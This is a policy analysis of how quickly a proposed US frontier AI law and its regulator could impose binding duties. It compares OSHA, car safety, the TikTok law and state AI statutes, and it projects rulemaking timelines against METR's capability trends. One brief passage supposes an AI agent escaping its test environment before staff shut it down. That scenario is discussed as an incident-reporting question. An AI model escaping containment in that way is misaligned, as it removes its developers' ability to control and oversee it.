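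The window opened on April 28, 1971, according to a decision by OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA citations. A month later, the Department of Labor published a large collection of standards. It said in the notice that it had adopted only the mandatory parts of texts from two private bodies, the American National Standards Institute and the National Fire Protection Association, and that it encouraged employers to follow the advisory parts.

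In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a scaffolding standard because the Labor Department had changed "should" to "shall" in the private standard it had adopted without taking comments on the change. Other provisions were valid but silly, because the people who wrote them had never expected an inspector to fine anyone over them. OSHA revoked 928 provisions in 1978 after years of ridicule.

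The limits on chemicals in workplace air have been a more serious problem. OSHA took most of them from lists drawn up in the 1960s. It tried to update several hundred at once in 1989, but a court struck down the new limits in 1992 because the agency had not justified each one separately. Most of the 1971 limits are still in force, and OSHA advises employers to look at newer ones. The agency adopted the standards in a month using the quick procedure, but that procedure expired after two years, so it had to use the slow one to correct them.

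The process went better for car safety. The law that President Johnson signed on September 9, 1966, required the government to issue its first standards by January 31, 1967, and to base them on existing ones. A new agency proposed them in December and issued 20 on the day of the deadline, 144 days after the signing. The agency drew on industry standards and the government's requirements for the cars it bought. Manufacturers had to comply from January 1, 1968.

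The car-safety agency took comments and still finished faster than the FRONTIER Act would require. But many cars already met most of the standards, and engineers had agreed on how to test brakes and windscreens. The agency took about 15 years to require airbags or automatic seat belts, which most cars did not have.

An office could quickly make existing voluntary AI guidance binding, such as NIST's 2023 risk-management framework. But most of this guidance describes how a company should organise its work and doesn't set a test result at which it must hold back a model, so companies would mostly have to document what they already do. To avoid OSHA's problem, Congress would also need to let the office amend borrowed guidance as easily as it had adopted it, at least for the first few years.

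### The state laws on frontier AI

Three states have already written duties for frontier developers into statute. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with the June draft of the federal bill and finds that all four have much the same structure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. All three states use the threshold of 10^26 operations.

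| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Time from signing | 94 days | Just over a year | Five to six months |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

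Ninety-four days is about half the time the FRONTIER Act would give its regulator to write rules. California could move that quickly because several large developers had already published voluntary frameworks and the law mostly requires them to publish a framework and follow it.

This leaves the developer to write the standard it must meet. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing a coding model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that also had another capability. A state rule on what frameworks must contain might have prevented the dispute. Companies can also write frameworks with little detail, as xAI did with the one Bullock criticised.

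Outsiders can't yet judge the incident reports. Developers send them confidentially to California's emergency office, which has to publish its first anonymised summary in 2027.

New York has opened registration for large developers before the start date, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The longer wait for audits makes sense because developers can publish a document on their own, but the independent auditors they would need do not yet exist.

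### What the FRONTIER Act would require with no rules at all

Suppose Congress passed the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives and the new office never issued a regulation. Apart from emergency orders, which need no rules either, developers would have these duties:

| Duty | When it would bind | What the office must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | On enactment | Nothing |
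| Tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that threatens lives | On enactment | Nothing |
| Report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours | When the reporting channel opens | Open the channel, due by day 180 |
| Send regular summaries of the risks from internal use | When the second channel opens | Open the channel, due by day 180 |
| Publish and follow a framework, and hire an outside auditor | After one year | Nothing |
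| Register and pay a fee | After one year | Provide a form and set the fee |
| Hire a licensed verifier | One year after the first suitable licence | Write the licensing rule and approve a verifier |

The transparency report requirement would take effect first. The bill sets no later date for it, so, like the tobacco age, it would apply from signing. Developers would have to describe the risk assessments they had carried out under their frameworks, but they would not need a framework until a year later. Until then, a company without one could comply by publishing little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

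The registration requirement has a drafting problem. After one year, a large developer could not develop, release or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee, and the penalty would be $10,000 a day. But the Under Secretary must first prescribe the form and set the fee. If the office did neither by then, every large developer would technically be breaking the law. A court would surely not punish a company for failing to file a form that did not exist, but Congress could avoid the question by letting developers register by letter.

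Only the Justice Department could sue until the office wrote the opt-in rule for state attorneys general. For most of the duties above, the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

Some of the terms would be hard to apply without a rule. The bill does not define "loss of control" of a model, which is one of its four kinds of critical safety incident. If an AI agent got out of its test environment and staff shut it down ten minutes later, the developer would have to decide within 72 hours whether that counted. Some companies might report every such event and others none, and the first official answer could come from a judge two years later. The office could reduce the uncertainty much sooner by publishing guidance with examples, though this would not bind the courts.

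### The TikTok law

A statute can set a clear duty, take effect on time, survive a Supreme Court challenge and still go unenforced. On April 24, 2024, President Biden signed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business within 270 days. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, which could in theory total $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on January 17, 2025, and it took effect two days later.

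The law worked for a short time. TikTok shut down in the United States on the evening of January 18, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. On January 20, President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. The statute allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. Trump had not certified this, and he renewed the pause several times. Apple and Google restored the app in February after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. ByteDance handed control of the American business to a joint venture on January 22, 2026, just over a year late.

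The threat of the law probably helped to produce the sale, so the law did not fail completely. But courts rarely review a decision not to enforce a law, and almost nobody else had the right to sue. The FDA's regulation of e-cigarettes has had a milder version of the same problem. After its 2016 rule, the agency gave manufacturers 24 to 36 months before it would act against products that lacked its authorisation, according to Truth Initiative's *Final deeming regulation at a glance*. In May 2026 it issued guidance that let some products stay on sale while it considered their applications, which health groups are now challenging in court (Tobacco Law Blog's *Advertising and Marketing* covers the case).

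A president therefore can't repeal a duty written into the statute, as they could a rule, but can still ignore it. Congress could protect an AI law better by letting state attorneys general sue from the first day, without waiting for an opt-in rule.

### When a statute goes out of date

A common complaint about regulating AI is that rules take too long and will be obsolete when they arrive. Statutory duties are a good answer to the delay, but obsolescence is an even greater concern for them, because only Congress can amend them, while an agency can amend its own rules.

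The threshold of 10^26 operations is the clearest example. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations to train in 2027 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029, a ninth of the threshold, and its developer would have no duties to the federal government under the act. A company could also stay below the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, unless regulators counted the large model's computing power too.

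The July text directs the Under Secretary to set the threshold where it best separates dangerous models from harmless ones. But it allows only increases, so an Under Secretary who found the threshold too high at one of the two-yearly reviews could not lower it. The European Union's AI Act sets its equivalent threshold at 10^25 and lets the European Commission change it. Congress could likewise allow decreases, perhaps with a long notice period so that small companies would not suddenly become regulated.

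Counting from the signature also makes statutes look faster than they are, because it leaves out the time Congress takes to agree. Nine years passed between the Supreme Court's decision on tobacco and the act that reversed its effect. Congress closed the synthetic-nicotine gap more quickly, but it did so in a must-pass spending bill, and few changes to an AI law would get into one.

Publication, incident reports and registration are the duties best suited to the statute, because they depend little on how the technology develops. Test methods and thresholds will need frequent changes, so the office should be able to revise them by rule. Congress would still have to give each statutory duty its own start date. If it made a simple duty wait for a difficult rule, as it did with the cigarette warnings, developers could delay both by suing over the rule.

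## A timeline estimate for a frontier AI regulator

If the president signed a frontier AI law on June 30, 2027, ordinary notice and comment would probably produce a binding rule on safety frameworks in early 2030. An interim final rule could take effect in the spring of 2028 if Congress expressly authorised one. Both estimates depend on guesses about how a new office would perform, so their ranges are wide.

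The signing date is an assumption. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute commentary, that many members of the new Congress want strong AI regulation. But a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. If he signed a law six months later than assumed, all the estimates would be about six months later too, but the next inauguration would still be on January 20, 2029.

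### Why 180 days is too short

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require the first rules by December 27, 2027. The White House can take up to 90 days for each of its two reviews, so the reviews and a 60-day comment period could take 240 days, not counting drafting. Recent reviews have taken about 75 days each, but two reviews of that length and a 30-day comment period would still use up all 180 days available.

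To meet the deadline, the office would need something like this schedule:

| Stage | Days | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a head and borrow staff | 45 | The TSA's first head took office after 49 days |
| Draft the proposal | 40 | The OCC took seven months to propose its stablecoin rule |
| White House review | 20 | A routine nuclear fee rule took 22 days |
| Public comment | 30 | The shortest period agencies generally allow |
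| Answer comments and revise | 22 | The Energy Department took 63 days to receive and process comments on washing machines |
| Second White House review | 20 | The same nuclear fee rule took 20 days |
| Publish | 3 | Agencies averaged 17 days after White House approval |

Under this schedule, the office would publish its final rule 75 days after the proposal, 24 days faster than the washing-machine rule took. The car-safety agency finished its first standards in 144 days, but the White House was not yet reviewing rules this way.

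Waiving the White House's review of the proposal would free up 20 days in this schedule, and an interim final rule would free up 72. Commerce lawyers could also start drafting once one chamber had passed the bill. This would take few resources, and the work would be wasted only if the bill failed or changed a lot.

Two other dates in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would fit badly with a June signing. The Under Secretary's first annual report on safety incidents would be due on January 1, 2028, five days after the deadline for opening the channel developers would use to report them. GAO would have to describe the market for licensed verifiers by June 30, 2028, probably before any verifiers had been licensed.

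### Adding up the stages

The estimate for an ordinary rule applies to the rule setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The shorter rule on model changes could arrive some months earlier. The figures are in months, and the office would exceed the high figure for each stage about one time in ten.

| Stage | Low | Central | High | Reason for the central figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 1.5 | 4 | 12 | Agencies take about 100 days to fill a job |
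| Drafting | 3 | 8 | 24 | Slightly longer than the OCC, which had experienced staff |
| Review of the proposal | 1 | 2.5 | 6 | The usual length in 2025 |
| Comment | 1 | 2 | 4 | A 60-day period |
| Revision | 3 | 8.5 | 18 | Puts the time from proposal to publication between the median of 12 months and the mean of 18 |
| Review of the final rule | 1 | 2.5 | 6 | The usual length in 2025 |
| Publication and wait | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 17 days to publish, then 60 days for a major rule |

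The set-up and drafting figures are the least certain. Axios (2024) reported that agencies hired more than 150 AI professionals in the six months after President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, and a White House official described many strong applicants who knew they would earn less. An office that needed 30 or 40 people could recruit quickly in a good year, but applicants may be harder to find after the cuts and resignations of 2025 and 2026. The drafting figure could be far too low, since the EPA spent four years preparing each of its air rules and CISA took two years to propose its rule on cyber incidents.

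The central figures add up to 30 months, but some of the work can overlap. Borrowed staff could start drafting about a month after the signing, while the office was still recruiting, which would save roughly three months. Staff can also sort comments as they arrive. But the comment period cannot start until the proposal is published, and the 60-day wait cannot start until the final rule is published. The office could in theory write all three sets of rules at the same time, though with a small staff the same few lawyers would be working on each.

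Adding up the median time for each stage also underestimates the total, because each stage is more likely to run very late than very early. Suppose a rule has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking 12. The medians add up to four months. But there is only a 36% chance that both stages take two months, and a 64% chance that at least one takes 12, so the median total is 14 months.

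Rulemaking times have a long tail. For example, six of the major rules that the Cato Institute timed took more than ten years. If the stages in the table are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for durations with a long tail, the median total rises from 30 months to about 35. Subtracting the three months of overlap gives 32 months, or the end of February 2030. Under these assumptions, the rule would have about a 10% chance of taking effect within 21 months and about a 10% chance of taking more than 53.

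The stages are not really independent, because the White House would hurry all of them if it wanted the rule and could slow them all if it disliked it. The true range is therefore probably wider in both directions.

### The chance of a court delay

Lawsuits need a separate term in the estimate because courts delay only a few rules, but delay those for a very long time. The Cato Institute left lawsuits out of its timings because their length is so hard to predict.

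Challengers sued over 76% of the EPA's major rules, which are the closest match for a frontier AI rule. Assuming, as a guess, that a third of those suits led a court to suspend the rule before it took effect, the chance of a court delay would be about one in four.

The July text does not specify a court for suits against rules, so they would start in a district court. Cases appealed from there to the D.C. Circuit take a median of about 36 months. The framework rule therefore has roughly a three-in-four chance of taking effect on schedule and a one-in-four chance of being delayed by up to three years, until early 2033. Averaging the two outcomes would add nine months to the central date, making it November 2030, but the rule would be unlikely to take effect then in either case.

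### Four routes compared

The dates below count from a signing on June 30, 2027, and leave out court delays. The first three routes all concern the safety frameworks of large developers. An emergency order would restrict a single model, and its dates assume that officials already knew of a danger when the president signed.

| Route | Low | Central | High | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notice and comment | March 2029: few stages run late | February 2030: the sum of the stages, adjusted for overlap and long tails | November 2031: drafting or revision runs far over | Low for the exact date, fairly high that it falls after the next inauguration |
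| Interim final rule that Congress expressly authorised | January 2028: the office meets the 180-day deadline and the rule takes effect 30 days later | April 2028: the chemical-plant rule took eight months, plus two for a new office | December 2028: set-up alone takes a year, as it did at the CFPB | Moderate |
| Duty written into the statute | October 2027: California gave developers 94 days | June 2028: the July text gives them a year | December 2028: about the wait Illinois allows before audits start | High, once Congress has chosen the date |
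| Emergency order | July 2027: the Secretary needs no rules first | Late July 2027: the TSA issued its first pipeline directive within three weeks of the attack | September 2027: officials argue over whether the danger is imminent | High for the speed, low for whether anyone would use the power |

The interim rule could be in force before developers had to publish their frameworks in June 2028, so developers would know the minimum requirements when writing them. Under ordinary notice and comment, developers would follow frameworks they had designed themselves for about 20 months before the government's requirements arrived. Some developers would probably write little more than xAI did for California.

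On these figures, an ordinary rule has about a 1 in 20 chance of taking effect before the January 2029 inauguration. That is probably a little too pessimistic, because an administration that badly wanted to finish could speed up every stage at once, as the Obama administration did with many health-insurance and banking rules.

### Checking the estimate against past rules

Six rules that Congress ordered in new statutes give a rough check. The times run from the president's signature to the final rule's publication.

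| Rule | Months | What the agency already had |
|---|---|---|
| OCC stablecoin rule | 15 | Full staff and decades of similar rules |
| CFPB money-transfer rule | 18 | A proposal from the Federal Reserve |
| CFPB rule on larger non-bank firms | 24 | A year to set up before it opened |
| CFPB mortgage rule | 30 | A proposal from the Federal Reserve |
| FDA's first main food-safety rules | 56 | An established agency |
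| CISA cyber-incident rule | At least 57 | An established agency and a voluntary reporting system |

The median for the six rules is 27 months, compared with 30 months to publication in the central estimate. The two figures are encouragingly close, but six rules are a small, non-random sample. The agencies all started better equipped than the new AI office would be, though the office would have fewer rules to write, which might partly offset that disadvantage.

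Interim rules have come much faster, in six weeks at the TSA and six days at the Small Business Administration. But Congress had already decided the main points of both, so the chemical-plant rule is the better comparison.

Forecasts of AI rulemaking have a poor record. In early 2024 the lawyers Raul and Mushka predicted that requirements under Biden's executive order would almost certainly be in force before the European Union had adopted and implemented its AI Act. They had good reason, since the White House had just announced that agencies had met every 90-day deadline in the order. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August.

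Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made a similar mistake with the AI Diffusion rule on chip exports. When she announced it in January 2025, she said the 120-day comment period would let the next administration listen to industry and that she expected some changes, according to The Washington Times (2025). On the 120th day, the new administration said it would rescind the whole rule.

These forecasts were about right on how fast officials could work but wrong about the politics, and any estimate that runs past January 2029 is likely to get the politics wrong too.

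### What would move the central date

The effects below are rough judgements, and each assumes that nothing else changes.

| Change | Ordinary rule | Interim rule |
|---|---|---|
| No change | February 2030 | April 2028 |
| The Senate must confirm the head, and no interim official can sign | May 2030 | August 2028 |
| CAISI's staff join the office at the start | November 2029 | February 2028 |
| A new president supports the law but reviews pending rules | May 2030 | No change |
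| A new president opposes the law | No useful estimate | Already in force, but vulnerable |
| Suits must go straight to the D.C. Circuit | No change, but a court delay would be shorter | The same |

#### A Senate-confirmed head

A slow confirmation would delay an interim rule more than an ordinary one. Career staff could spend most of a year drafting an ordinary proposal before anyone needed to sign it, although a new head would probably want changes. An interim rule would be ready sooner and would have to wait for the head to arrive. If the office published it in late July 2028, it would also miss the cautious May deadline for avoiding disapproval by the next Congress.

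#### CAISI's staff

Inheriting CAISI's staff would bring an ordinary rule forward by about three months. Eliminating set-up entirely would save only about one of those months, because set-up mostly overlaps with drafting. The other two would come from the staff's knowledge of the developers and their models. The office would still need regulatory lawyers and economists.

#### A new president

On the central schedule, the office would publish its proposal around September 2028, two months before the presidential election, and the next administration would have to answer the comments. Even a friendly administration would take a few months to appoint people and read the draft. A hostile one could let the work stop, and safety groups would have to sue for a deadline. The advocacy group that sued the CFPB over its missing small-business rule got a final rule about four years later. An interim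 rule would already bind developers by then, though the administration could decline to enforce it.

#### Limits on lawsuits

Congress can do a good deal about court delays by choosing the court and setting a time limit for suing. A clause might read:

> (1) A person may challenge a regulation under this Act only by a petition to the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, filed within 60 days after publication or, for a company the Act did not yet cover, within 60 days after the Act first covers it. (2) The court shall decide the petition within 270 days. (3) No court may review the regulation in an action to enforce it.

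The first paragraph would stop challengers from choosing a sympathetic district judge. If the court suspended the framework rule for about 17 months, the usual length of a direct case, the rule could take effect in July 2031 instead of as late as early 2033. The court can move faster when it has to. It decided the challenge to the TikTok law seven months after the company filed it, under a statute that sent the case directly to that court. No one can penalize a court for missing the deadline in paragraph 2, but judges generally try to meet deadlines.

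Paragraph 3 responds to *McLaughlin Chiropractic*, which usually lets defendants dispute an agency's reading of a statute years later. The July text of the FRONTIER Act already has similar provisions for emergency orders. It bars courts from re-examining a final order in an enforcement case and gives the district court ten days to set a schedule once a developer sues. The sponsors could extend these provisions to rules with little extra drafting.

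The clause has a drawback for developers, who might not notice a flaw in a rule until they had tried to comply with it. Congress could let them petition again if new facts emerged. The clause would not cover suits over the office's failure to issue a rule, so a safety group could still file such a suit in California.

### How much AI could change in the meantime

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress partly by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software work, double about every 3.6 months.

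At that rate, a rule that took two years would span 6.7 doublings, a hundredfold increase. An ordinary rule that took 32 months, the central estimate, would span almost nine, about a 470-fold increase. An interim rule that took ten months would span fewer than three, a sevenfold increase.

Public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. On the same trend, they would pass 100 hours around the time of the signing and 10,000 hours, or five years of one person's full-time work, two years later. The last figure is not a reliable forecast, because it assumes the trend continues far longer than anyone has observed at this pace. METR also finds that progress is getting harder to measure.

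The trend describes only some kinds of work. In its update, METR found models weaker at tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A safety regulator should still worry most about fast progress on tasks that a computer can check, since breaking into a network is one of them. But a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

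AI progress could also speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. If time horizons came to double every 1.8 months, they would double more than 13 times during a rulemaking that took two years.

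#### Rules that name a test or a threshold

Under the central figures, 13.5 months pass between proposal and publication, long enough for time horizons to increase 13-fold. If the best models passed a test half the time when the office proposed it, the test would probably be far too easy by the time developers had to use it.

The office could not count on AI to write the replacement tests, because when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. If each new test needed its own notice and comment, it would be out of date before it was binding. The July text requires the Under Secretary to review the framework rule at least once a year, but a year spans more than three doublings, and amending the rule would then take at least another year.

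A rule that set criteria for tests would last longer than one that named a specific test. For example, for each dangerous capability, the rule could require developers to use at least two tests on which no released model had scored above 50% when testing began. The tests would change without a new rule. The office could also keep a list of approved tests and update it by notice. A list would be simpler for developers to follow, but they could argue that each update was a new binding rule that had skipped public comment.

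Once a model can reliably help someone build a weapon, a harder test of the same ability adds little, and the rule should focus on whether the safeguards work. An office could therefore write the framework rule in two parts, one setting criteria for tests and the other requiring evidence that the safeguards work whenever the tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Evidence about safeguards can also go out of date as attackers get better models, so developers would have to gather it again for every major release.

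Thresholds for who must comply have a similar problem. Suppose the office proposed extra duties for any model with a time horizon above 1,000 hours, when only one or two models had reached that level. By the time the rule took effect, every large developer would probably have such a model, and some much smaller companies might too. The office could instead set the threshold relative to the best model, for example by covering any model that scores within a certain distance of it on current tests. That would keep the number of companies manageable, but it would exempt older models as better ones appeared, even though the older ones would be as dangerous as before.
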